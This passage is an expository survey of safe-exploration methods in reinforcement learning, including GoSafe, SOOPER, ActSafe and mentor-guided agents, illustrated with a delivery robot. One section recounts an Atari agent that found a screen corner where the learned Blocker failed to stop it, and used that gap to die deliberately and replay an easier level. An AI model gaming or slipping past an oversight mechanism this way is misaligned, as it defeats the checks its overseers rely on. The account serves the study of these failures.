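The noise term shrinks as measurements accumulate, but the first term does not, because averaging over neighbouring cells blurs real differences between them. In the experiments L was 0.08 and the bandwidth was 1, so the uncertainty always stayed above 0.08. A safe cell with a margin below 0.08 might remain uncertified however often the rover measured it. The saving in computing time also has to be weighed against the extra driving, which may be the greater burden on a real rover.

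SafeMDP, GoOSE and CoLSAFE-MDP assume someone already knows where each move leads. ActSafe and SOOPER relax this assumption by having the agent learn a world model.

### Safe settings beyond a gap

The starting set can cause a stall even when L is right and there is no gap. With spring settings 0.1 apart and an L of 1, the robot needs a lower bound of 0.1 to certify the next setting. If its only starting setting has a true margin of 0.08, it will never certify a second one. In the example with the gap, a technician may know from another robot that 1.6, on the far side, is safe. Adding 1.6 to the starting set would lead the robot to the better settings there.

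Without such help, the robot has to try something it can't certify as safe. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to do this by monitoring the trial and intervening if necessary, whereas SafeOpt chooses a setting and waits for the result. Most robots don't fail instantly, so a computer can switch to a fallback policy before the robot reaches a safety limit.

Their algorithm, also called GoSafe, begins with ordinary SafeOpt. When SafeOpt can't expand the safe set any further, GoSafe starts trials from different physical conditions to learn where a known policy can still recover control. It then tries uncertified settings from anywhere in the permitted range. If the robot reaches the edge of the conditions from which it can recover, GoSafe switches to the fallback policy and records the interruption. If the trial ends without an interruption, the new setting joins the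 safe set and ordinary expansion starts again from there.

The delivery robot might first learn that returning the springs to the factory setting always steadies the tray, as long as the shaking has not passed a certain level. It could then try a setting of 1.25, detect the shaking building up and switch back before a parcel fell. At 1.6 the tray would stay steady for the whole trip, and the robot could then explore nearby settings.

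Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced on its end. They used 20 trials for the first stage and 100 for the second. In the third stage, the fallback policy interrupted most trials, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region. The best setting there was slightly better than the best in the first region, and the pole never fell.

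For comparison, the researchers also ran a method that discourages failures but allows them. In one run, it found a similarly good setting after 28 trials and dropped the pole 10 times. In another, it took 18 trials and dropped the pole 7 times. GoSafe avoided these failures but needed well over a hundred trials. The extra trials are worthwhile for a fragile robot, but probably not for a pendulum that someone can set upright again. Fiedler and colleagues similarly recommend SafeOpt and related methods for machines on which even one failure is unacceptable, and other methods where a few crashes do little damage.

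GoSafe can also get stuck. It is guaranteed to find the best setting overall only if, throughout the trial, that setting keeps the robot within the conditions from which GoSafe has learned to recover. If the best springs made the tray lurch briefly before it settled, GoSafe might interrupt every trial of them. It retries interrupted settings when it learns to recover from more conditions, but some may always look too dangerous.

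The method also depends on danger developing slowly enough to detect. On the pendulum, the sensors reported 50 times a second, and the switch had to happen far enough before the limit to cover the time between readings. Watching the trial would not save a parcel that one jolt could throw off the tray.

GoSafe also doesn't help a robot whose safe regions are separate physical places. A spring setting can be changed from 1.0 to 1.6 without trying the values in between, but a robot has to cross the space between two places. If the only way to a safe landing is down a staircase that the robot can't manage, someone has to carry it there.

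## Can practice in a learned world model replace risky practice?

A robot with a world model can practise a trip thousands of times without leaving the post room. This can produce a better plan, because the robot can compare far more routes, speeds and turns than it could drive. But the robot needs new data from the real world, not more imagined practice, to discover that its world model is wrong about a place it has never visited.

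The delivery robot's five networks predict that the east corridor will take 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 minutes. If the robot imagines a million trips through the corridor, the predictions stay just as far apart, because each network only repeats its own. Training all five on their average prediction would be worse, because they would come to agree on 4 minutes and the robot would become confident without any new data from the corridor.

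Li and colleagues trained their walking policies for ANYmal D on this kind of imagined experience. With the settings they list, 4,096 imagined robots each take 100 steps in each of 2,500 rounds of training. That is about a billion imagined steps, or 170 for each of the 6 million recorded steps. This was enough to learn a working gait from the recorded data, but they acknowledge that the policy "cannot explore beyond the dataset distribution".

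Practice in a learned model can still help an agent escape a pessimism trap by showing it which real data to collect. Because the networks' predictions about the corridor disagree, one real trip there would be informative, and the robot can use the model to plan a way there and back. It then makes the trip, retrains the model and plans again. The robot still needs a way to keep the real trips safe.

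### When to turn back

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a fallback policy and learns to do better. The fallback can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it may be slow as long as it is safe. Designers define safety by assigning a penalty to each unwanted event, such as a collision, and setting a limit on the expected total penalty per episode, which for the delivery robot is one trip.

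SOOPER's world model predicts what each action will lead to, with a margin of error that is wide where data are scarce. Any description of the world whose predictions stay inside those margins counts as plausible. The agent then estimates what it would cost to take one more action and hand over to the fallback policy. Ideally it would use the worst plausible description, but finding that is computationally impractical. It follows the model's average prediction instead and adds a penalty at each step:

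pessimistic cost = expected total of (cost + λ × uncertainty)

Here λ is the pessimism coefficient. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough λ, this figure is at least as high as the worst-case cost. The fallback policy takes over when

cost so far + pessimistic cost of one more action and then falling back ≥ budget

The full version also discounts later costs, but the following example leaves out discounting. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 10 points per trip and its fallback is to back slowly out of the corridor and take the western route.

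| Day and place | Cost so far | Pessimistic cost | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, corridor entrance | 1 | 6 | 7 | Go on |
| Monday, 5 metres in | 2 | 9 | 11 | Fall back |
| Tuesday, 5 metres in | 2 | 5 | 7 | Go on |
| Tuesday, 15 metres in | 3 | 8 | 11 | Fall back |

On Monday night the networks train on data from the first five metres. Their uncertainty falls there and, to a lesser extent, just beyond, so on Tuesday the same spot carries a lower penalty and the robot gets further. The robot only has to show in advance that it can take one more step and then retreat at acceptable risk, not that the whole corridor is safe.

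### Why practice ends at the handover

Between real trips, SOOPER trains a new policy inside the world model. This imagined task has no safety budget, but a trip ends wherever the fallback policy would take over in reality, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from that point. The agent also earns a bonus for passing through places where the model is uncertain. Uncertainty therefore makes a trip more attractive, but it also raises the estimated cost of falling back, which limits how far the robot may go.

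For the delivery robot, the western route is worth −6 and the whole corridor −3. If a handover occurs one minute into the corridor, the robot takes another minute to back out and six more to go west, so the trip is worth −8. Without a bonus, the robot would go west every day. If the unfamiliar stretch earns a bonus of 3, the interrupted trip is worth −5 and the robot tries it. As the robot gathers data, the handover point moves further along the corridor. Eventually an imagined trip reaches the laboratory without a handover and is worth −3 even with no bonus, so the robot no longer needs its fallback policy.

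If imagined trips did not end at handovers, the robot would imagine driving straight through to the laboratory and score −3, although in reality it would have to turn back after a minute. The policy would look excellent in imagined practice, while in reality the fallback interrupted it in the same place every day. Wendl and colleagues tested a version without these endings on a simulated race car and on CartpoleSwingup, in which a moving cart swings a pole upright, and its costs remained high. With the endings, costs fell and the agent used its fallback less and less.

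### What the theorems cover

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability set in advance, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. An expected cost is an average over chance events, so the guarantee doesn't rule out accidents. Suppose a fall down a lift shaft costs 1,000 points, the budget is 1 point, and nothing else has a cost. The robot could take a 0.1% risk of falling on each trip and stay within the budget, but over many trips a fall would become likely. Designers can reduce the risk by raising the cost of a fall or lowering the budget, but either change makes the robot turn back sooner.

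In the theory, the agent is also reset to a new starting state before each episode, so someone has to be able to recover the robot from wherever it ends up. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets and limiting the chance of entering particular states for future work.

Their second theorem concerns regret, measured against the best policy that keeps within the budget. Over N episodes, regret grows no faster than

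Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ is the most that the data could reveal about the world's dynamics. If Γ stayed nearly constant, this limit would grow with √N, much like the regret of the optimistic rule that Sentenac and colleagues study. But Γ usually grows as well, and the theorem guarantees that the average loss per episode will shrink towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. That is plausible for very smooth dynamics and harder to satisfy for a robot that bumps into things.

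Both theorems assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve and that the designers know how fast dynamics, costs and rewards can change, as well as a limit on the overall roughness of the dynamics. This limit is the same kind of quantity as SafeOpt's B, which engineers have no reliable way to work out.

The fallback policy must also meet two conditions. First, it must stay within the budget from the usual starting points under every description of the world that is plausible at the outset. Second, its future cost from any state must be no higher than the best policy's. A fire door that locks behind the robot would break the second condition if the fallback could only retreat, because the robot would push against the locked door until its battery ran out. More data would confirm that high cost, so the robot might never go through the door, even if the laboratory were just on the other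 side. Someone would have to give it a fallback that also worked beyond the door.

### Simulated tasks and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking, balancing and driving around obstacles. They trained each fallback policy in a simulator with slightly wrong physics, then let the agent continue learning under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training in all five tasks. It matched or outperformed every other method that did so. It also stayed within budget when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that ranged from −1 to 1.

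The researchers then tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit and ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward. In another experiment, the fallback came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without breaking the limit.

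These results are good evidence that an agent controlling a real machine can start with a cautious policy and gather the data to improve on it. They are weaker evidence about irreversible errors, since a small car that hits a tyre can usually drive again. The experiments also used groups of neural networks in place of the theory's smooth functions, and the networks' margins of error carry no comparable guarantee.

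The choice between safe fallbacks can affect how quickly an agent learns. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one its policy had trained on. Agents that learned a new policy from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes. Another agent started with the trained policy, but its only fallback was to brake when its safety rule intervened. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which fell back on a policy that kept making progress.

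### How much pessimism is too much?

Wendl and colleagues varied the pessimism coefficient λ in CartpoleSwingup. Raising it made the agent stay within its budget more consistently but perform worse. Because they changed only the coefficient, this is direct evidence of a trade-off between pessimism and exploration. But the effect was mild, since even the most pessimistic agents lost little performance, and the evidence comes from one simulated task.

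The experiments also varied the bonus for uncertainty. With too small a bonus, the agent explored too little to enlarge the region it could safely use. With too large a bonus, it spent episodes exploring that it could have spent earning reward. This loss mattered less as the number of episodes grew, because the agent could use what it had learned for longer.

Agents that only practise in a fixed model are much more sensitive to pessimism. ANYmal D stood still when Li and colleagues doubled the penalty that had worked well. *Acting in the Face of Uncertainty*, a bachelor's thesis (van Wolfswinkel, 2024), reports a similar pattern in a simplified version of the video game Breakout. An agent that planned in a learned model scored 6.28 on average without a penalty, 10.59 with five networks and a moderate penalty on their disagreement, and zero when the penalty was too large.

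The difference probably arises because SOOPER's agent can collect new data. A high λ makes it turn back early on the first trip, but that trip still reduces the uncertainty that λ multiplies, so the next trip can go further. In a fixed model, the penalty never falls because the uncertainty never does. SOOPER could still get stuck if λ were so high that the fallback policy took over before the agent reached anything unfamiliar. The delivery robot would then turn back at the corridor entrance every day without learning anything.

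### Exploring before starting work

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier algorithm from several of the same researchers, has the agent explore for a set number of episodes before it works on its task. During these episodes, the agent considers only policies that would stay within the safety limit under every plausible model, and picks the one it expects to lead it through the most uncertainty. More policies qualify as its uncertainty falls. The agent starts to pursue reward once the set episodes are over.

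The delivery robot would spend its first weeks exploring the building without delivering any parcels. SOOPER's robot would explore while it worked and might never enter rooms irrelevant to its deliveries. SafeOpt and GoOSE differ in the same way.

ActSafe has a safety theorem similar to SOOPER's. Its guarantee of good performance applies only after the exploration phase and only to policies that the agent can reach by expanding its initial safe set. The number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows at least with the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by 64 or more. As and colleagues needed far fewer episodes in two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, where the exploration phase lasted only ten. ActSafe incurred no safety costs in that time, while a version without pessimism broke the limits. ActSafe ended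 with a lower reward than that version, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

For harder tasks in which the agent saw only camera images, As and colleagues allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. They point out that an untrained neural network has no basis for acting safely. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, and afterwards ActSafe broke the safety limits much less often than the competing methods. However, these experiments do not show safe learning from the first step. For a real robot, someone would have to collect those first 200,000 steps under supervision or in a simulator.

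ActSafe's clearest advantage came in tasks where the agent received a reward only at the goal. A greedy version, which collected data only in pursuit of reward, did much worse in all three navigation tasks of this kind. In a similar version of the pole-swinging task, random actions did not help enough either. Only agents that used the model's uncertainty to decide where to explore learned anything useful there.

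### Should caution grow or shrink with experience?

Designers could also change the level of pessimism during training. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) study this in *SHAPO*, using a method without a world model. Before each change to the policy, SHAPO searches for a nearby version that would do worse and computes the update from that version. Searching further from the current policy makes the update more pessimistic.

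Mani and colleagues connect that distance, δ, to the amount of data with the formula

δ = z² / 2n

where n is the number of independent observations and z is how many standard deviations below its expected performance the policy might plausibly be. Their most common setting for δ was 0.0001. If δ stays there, 5,000 observations correspond to a z of 1, 20,000 to a z of 2 and 45,000 to a z of 3. Keeping the distance fixed therefore makes the agent prepare for less and less likely disappointments as its data accumulate.

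Mani and colleagues favour this schedule of increasing pessimism. They argue that mild pessimism early on leaves room to explore, and that stronger pessimism later guards against dangers the agent has learned about. The alternative is to fix z, so that the distance shrinks as data accumulate. However, an appendix to their paper recommends shrinking the distance, because more data should make the estimates more trustworthy.

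Their experiments don't settle the question. In a simulated navigation task, both schedules outperformed the same algorithm without SHAPO. With z fixed, preparing for the worst 1% of plausible outcomes and preparing for the worst 40% both worked well. The formula is also hard to take literally over a whole training run because, as Mani and colleagues acknowledge, successive steps are far from independent. Ten million steps would give a z of about 45, which corresponds to an absurdly unlikely disappointment.

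Both schedules change the uncertainty penalty, λ, by the same amount everywhere, which is a weakness when the agent has explored only part of its world. The delivery robot enters the corridor if λ is below 1. If λ rose from 0.5 to 2, the robot would try the corridor on the first day, which is useful if the corridor is safe and disastrous if it ends in a lift shaft. If λ fell from 2 to 0.5, the robot would spend months in the west wing and then enter the corridor knowing no more about it than before. SOOPER keeps λ fixed and lets the uncertainty fall, so the robot becomes less cautious only where its data justify it.

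### When the model is confidently wrong

All the methods that use a world model depend on its uncertainty being high where its predictions are poor. Li and colleagues checked this on the ANYmal D robot. As the model predicted further ahead, the disagreement among its five networks rose roughly in line with its errors. But they trained and tested the model on data from a policy that made the robot follow speed commands, so the test gives little evidence about situations that policy never produced.

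Li and colleagues' experiment with a real robot, ANYmal D, had the same limitation. The robot walked around inside a rectangle for about an hour, following random commands. If a command would have taken it outside, the program drew another, and after several failures it sent the robot back towards the centre. The resulting policy worked on the real robot. The researchers attribute much of this success to the narrow range of the data, which contained no falls or collisions, so the model only had to predict ordinary walking. The experiment shows that a robot can learn a real skill from an hour of data and a great deal of practice in the learned model, but it gives no reason to trust the model's predictions about falls.

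For *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) had to rebuild the method because the published code did not include the offline version or the data. In simulation, they confirmed that penalising uncertainty closes the gap between the rewards a policy earns in the learned model and those it earns when tested.

They also found that a model can look accurate and still be poor for practice. One model, trained mainly to predict eight steps ahead, had an error of 0.274 over 32 steps. Another, which learned to predict further ahead as its uncertainty fell, had a slightly larger error of 0.288. Over 160 steps, however, the first model's error was 0.458 and the second's was 0.389. A designer who checked only short predictions would therefore choose the worse model for an agent that practises long trips.

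The uncertainty estimate can be wrong too. Both teams used five networks that share most of their structure and differ only in their final layers. If the shared part mistakes a glass door for an open corridor, all five may make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its predictions vary. When Zymla and colleagues raised the share switched off from 10% to 80%, the typical uncertainty two steps ahead rose more than fourfold with the same data. In van Wolfswinkel's Breakout experiments, penalties based on dropout generally did not improve the score.

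Wang's simulated arena showed that even an accurate measure of uncertainty is not a measure of danger. A bonus for disagreement would have the same flaw as a penalty, because it would draw the robot towards whatever is hard to predict, whether or not that is useful to know.

Video models raise the same problem on a larger scale. They generate the camera images a robot would see if it took certain actions, so a policy could in principle practise inside the generated video. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know (2025)* identifies only one earlier attempt to measure uncertainty in such models. Its own method trains a video model with a scoring rule that rewards confidence that matches accuracy, so that the model can mark which parts of each image are likely to be wrong. On a real WidowX 250 robot arm, the method detected unfamiliar surroundings and actions, even when they had badly degraded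 the generated video.

The ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs would help a designer decide where imagined practice should stop, much as SOOPER ends an imagined trip at a handover. The robot-arm experiment tested whether the model had this ability, but not whether a policy trained inside the video would act safely when inputs were unfamiliar. A model that had learned from videos of many buildings might generate a convincing view of the east corridor before the delivery robot had ever been there. It would probably show an ordinary corridor, because most corridors are ordinary, and the robot would still have to go there to find out whether this one ended in an open lift shaft.

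## Can a period of supervision make the unfamiliar familiar?

A technician could drive the delivery robot through the east corridor by remote control, and by the next morning the corridor would be familiar to the robot. This would also be safer than sending the robot alone, because a technician can see an open lift shaft and avoid it.

That solves the problem for one corridor, but driving the robot everywhere is impractical. Theorists have therefore studied how an agent can decide when to call for help, and what it can safely do alone once it rarely calls.

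### Letting the mentor go first

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a mentor. The agent has a list of possible models of the world and a list of policies the mentor might follow. Both lists can be infinitely long. The agent gives each entry a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The true world and the mentor's true policy must be on the lists, but the world may contain traps and its rules may change over time.

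To plan, the agent selects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β (beta). It then picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best.

Suppose the delivery robot gives a weight of 99% to a model with a clear corridor and 1% to a model with a lift shaft. With β at 0.95, it keeps only the first model and drives into the corridor without asking anyone. With β at 0.995, it has to keep both, and because the corridor is fatal in one of them, it goes west.

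So far, raising β only makes the robot more likely to get trapped. What can free it is the rule for handing over control. Before each action, the agent draws one world model and one mentor policy at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the reward that this mentor would earn in this world. If that value is X, the pessimistic value of the agent's own best plan is Y, and Z is a positive random number, the mentor chooses the action when

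X > Y + Z

The mentor also chooses when Y is zero, that is, when every available plan is worthless in at least one of the models the agent kept.

Values here run from 0 to 1. Suppose the western route has a pessimistic value of 0.5, and the robot draws the clear-corridor model and a mentor who uses the corridor, which gives an X of 0.8. If Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the robot hands control to the mentor with a probability of 0.3/2, or 15%. If the mentor then takes the corridor and arrives safely, the lift-shaft model loses all its weight because it predicted a fall. The robot's pessimistic value rises to about 0.8, and it has little reason to ask again.

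Cohen and Hutter prove a similar result for the general case. With probability 1, the agent's policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

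### The price of never being first

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the robot's first fall down a staircase. Designers don't have to foresee the event or know how to describe it, although a program with limited time and memory must in principle be able to recognise it. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at least

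1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the weight that the agent gives the true world model at the start. The constant c is the starting weight of an imaginary twin model divided by w. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until the event happens, then never gives any reward again.

Leike and Hutter used twins like this to trap an agent in a foolish policy, but in this theorem the twin protects the agent. Until the event happens, the twin fits the data as well as the true model does, so its weight stays at c times the true model's. While that weight exceeds 1 − β, the agent must include the twin in its worst-case calculation. Any action that would cause the event then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or hands over to the mentor.

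The protection can fail if misleading data push the true model's weight too low. With β at 0.9999 and c at 0.1, the weight has to stay above 0.001. For a Bayesian agent, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If the weight starts at 0.01, it would have to fall tenfold to reach the threshold, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The chance drops to at most 0.2% if a long period under the mentor's control has first raised the weight to 0.5, because it would then have to fall 500-fold.

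| β | Starting weight w | Guaranteed probability, with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | No guarantee |

Cohen and Hutter suggest such a mentor-led period as a practical way to make w large. Models that mispredict what happens while the mentor is in control lose weight, but a false model that is wrong only about places the mentor never visits keeps its weight relative to the true one. A long but repetitive period of supervision may therefore raise w less than its length suggests.

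The theorem also applies to unprecedented events that are harmless, such as driving through the east corridor for the first time. A sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably leave that to the mentor, and if the mentor never goes there, the robot may never go either.

Nobody can run this agent as described, except with very simple lists of models, because the calculations are intractable. The performance results also hold only in the limit, so a building manager can't use them to predict how long the robot will need help.

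### Asking only when a situation is new

Plaut and colleagues do provide a rate. The agent in their 2025 paper never observes its reward. It learns only from what the mentor does when it asks, and its regret is the mentor's expected reward minus its own when both start from the same place. At each step, one version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent predicts the mentor's action by a weighted vote among candidate policies.
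2. It searches its earlier requests for a similar state, within a set distance, where the mentor took that same action.
3. If it finds one, it acts on its prediction. Otherwise it asks, and copies the mentor.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, and reduces the weight of policies that would have given the wrong answer.

The robot therefore asks the mentor what to do when it reaches an unfamiliar state, whereas an uncertainty penalty would have made it take a detour. Each answer makes a small area familiar. If the mentor turns east at the junction, the robot turns east, finds that nothing nearby matches its records, and asks again a little further on.

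As in the group's earlier paper, the mentor's action in one state must be nearly as good in a similar state. The mentor must also follow a pattern the agent can learn; otherwise, the impossibility result in that paper applies.

Over T steps, both the regret and the number of requests grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions, or separate measurements, that describe a state. A robot that needs to know only its position along a corridor has an n of 1. Adding its speed, heading, charge, load and the positions of a few people soon brings n to 10. The next table ignores constants and logarithms.

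| Dimensions n | Exponent | Requests in a million steps | Steps until requests average 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10^44 |

The agent has to make so many requests because the mentor's answers must cover the whole space. If one answer covers 10 centimetres, a 10-metre line needs 100 answers and a 10-metre square needs 10,000. Each further dimension of the same size multiplies the number by 100.

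These figures are an upper limit for difficult cases. The limit also depends on how widely the agent's states are spread, so a robot that stays within a few similar corridors would need fewer requests. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data recorded before the agent starts work could reduce the number of requests considerably, but they acknowledge that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of distance between states. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish a glass door from an open corridor, the measured distance is small and the robot drives on without asking.

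### An adviser who is only sometimes right

A robot that copies a mentor who always goes west has no regret by this standard, since it does as well as the mentor. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* uses a higher standard, the best possible policy, and makes different assumptions about the mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least some minimum chance of choosing an action that is best in the long run.

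Because the advisor never does anything ruinous, each action the advisor takes is evidence that the action is safe in that situation. The agent can then repeat it any number of times. If a technician usually goes west but uses the corridor on one trip in ten, the robot needs ten supervised trips on average to see the corridor used once. After that, it can use the corridor every day, even though the technician doesn't.

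Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, it delegates the decision to the advisor. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, because a single far-fetched one could otherwise keep it delegating.

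For an agent that plans about a million steps ahead, the formula gives only about 32 delegations and a total regret of about 32,000, before constants. But with 100 hypotheses, one constant factor alone multiplies both numbers by 1,000. This raises the regret limit to about 32 million, which is useless because the agent can lose at most one point per step, or about a million in total. The theorem shows that the agent needs help with a shrinking share of its decisions as its horizon grows, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how much help to provide.

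| Source | Possible worlds | What the mentor must do | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Any on a list that may be infinite | Follow some policy on the agent's list | At least the mentor's, in the limit |
| Plaut and colleagues | Unlimited states, with similar actions suiting similar states | Follow a learnable pattern | Average loss against the mentor shrinks to zero |
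| *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | A finite list, with finite states and actions | Avoid every trap and sometimes choose a best action | Average loss against the best policy shrinks to zero |

### Watching every frame

The theorems measure supervision by the number of requests, but a person who has to be ready to intervene may need to watch all the time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured this labour in three Atari games. The learning programs they used are now old, but the method for calculating the labour is still useful.

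"Trial without Error" treats certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over permanently.

Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but none in Pong or Space Invaders with it. In Road Runner, deaths continued under oversight, but the rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

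An earlier Blocker for Road Runner kept the death rate low at first but failed after 16 million frames of training. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay the first level, where points were easier to earn. It found that it could die in the top right corner of the screen without being blocked, probably because that position didn't resemble the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate twentyfold.

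In Pong, Saunders and colleagues also tried ending the blocking after the supervised period and relying on large penalties instead, but the agent still caused occasional catastrophes. They attribute this to forgetting. By their account, once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it had to cause new catastrophes to relearn how bad they were. This is almost the reverse of a pessimism trap, since avoidance deprived the agent of the data that would have kept it cautious.

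They estimate the labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, supervision took about four and a half hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). It was this short because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. An agent that had already learned some caution might attempt one only once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would then take 110 days. Supervising a cautious agent this way takes much longer because the person spends nearly all the time watching it when it isn't attempting a catastrophe.

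### People at the controls

Blocking prevents errors but does not help a hesitant robot make progress. In more recent work, people also take over and show the robot what to do. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which a robot learns from its own attempts and from a person's corrections. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on the real robot, the system succeeded every time on nearly all the tasks, and people intervened less as training went on.

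Results vary with the task. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL succeeded only 10% of the time on a difficult assembly task after 140 minutes. The paper's own method, PACT, reached 62.5% in 122 minutes and cut average training time across tasks from 80.7 minutes to 63.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when human supervisors step in. Eight participants supervised simulated robots in 24 runs, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. They tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while, whereas earlier simulations of human supervisors had often assumed that people react to a single bad action. The participants' corrections were often poor, and worse on average than the demonstrations people gave when they controlled the whole task.

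Copying such corrections exactly would teach the robot bad habits. *ROVE* (2026) gives the same warning about humanoid robots, where interventions can be hesitant, inefficient or wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues' algorithm, Q-OIL, treats a correction mainly as a hint about where to explore. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of the action the person took, but keeps it out of the estimates for earlier actions. Otherwise, the robot could learn to repeat the mistakes that led the person to intervene. The bonus matters less as interventions become rarer.

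On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than the competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort, though only one person supervised the arm. In a further test, a two-armed robot using Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. Q-OIL is optimistic only about things that a person has just done, which is much safer than being optimistic about anything unfamiliar.

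### Dangers the mentor misses

A person supervising an agent has to recognise every sequence of actions that leads to disaster, including strange ones that no human would attempt. The death in the corner in Road Runner shows that this is hard even for a program trained on human decisions. Saunders and colleagues also made the job easier by choosing only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Many real accidents become unavoidable earlier.

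Cohen and Hutter reply that a mentor who demonstrates doesn't need this skill. People's ordinary habits keep them away from many dangers they never notice, and an agent that rarely does anything new will avoid most of them too. This is a good argument for having the mentor act rather than only watch.

The theorem protects the robot less well when the mentor has been lucky. Suppose a technician drives the robot over a loose floor grating that happens to hold. Crossing the grating is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing it every day. Kosoy's agent would take one crossing as proof that the grating was safe, because it assumes that its advisor never makes a fatal mistake.

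Another remedy is to teach a robot about failure before it starts training on real tasks. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm recorded examples of failures, such as pushing an object out of reach, and of recoveries from near-failures. A world model trained on these examples predicts a few steps ahead, and a recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. During training on real tasks, this reduced failures that required a person's help by 73.1% on average, and performance rose by 11.3%. The world model and recovery policy stayed fixed during this training, so they could not learn from kinds of failure missing from the examples.

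### Places the mentor never goes

The delivery robot reaches the laboratory in six minutes every day. It never stalls, so a supervisor like those in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study would see no reason to touch the controls. The robot could spend months under supervision without anyone showing it the corridor.

*π*0.6* (2025), which describes a robot that learned to fold laundry and make espresso, reports a similar limit. Corrections from experts helped the robot avoid large mistakes and learn behaviour it would not have discovered alone. But taking over interrupts the robot, and even experts correct it inconsistently. Corrections alone were therefore unlikely to improve subtler things such as overall speed, and a three-minute detour is a fault of this kind.

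Asking for help solves this only if the mentor sometimes takes the useful action. If the technician uses the corridor on one trip in ten, there is a 99.5% chance that 50 supervised trips will include it at least once. At one trip in a hundred, the chance is 39%. If the technician always goes west, more supervised trips don't help. Cohen and Hutter's robot would gradually conclude that its mentor never uses the corridor and stop asking, but it would still assign the lift shaft a 1% probability.

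A simple remedy is to plan the supervised period around the gaps in the robot's data. The robot's networks already predict, on average, that the corridor is the faster route, although their estimates vary widely. A program could list every unvisited place with a similarly promising average estimate for the technician. The program would choose trips optimistically, and the technician would keep them safe. The list would still miss places that the networks wrongly rate as poor, so the technician should add some trips that aren't on it.

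### Cutting the labour

One supervised trip down a single corridor takes only a few minutes, so the time supervision requires is hardly an objection there. It is a stronger objection when a robot has thousands of unfamiliar situations to learn about, or when the danger is so rare that someone has to watch for months.

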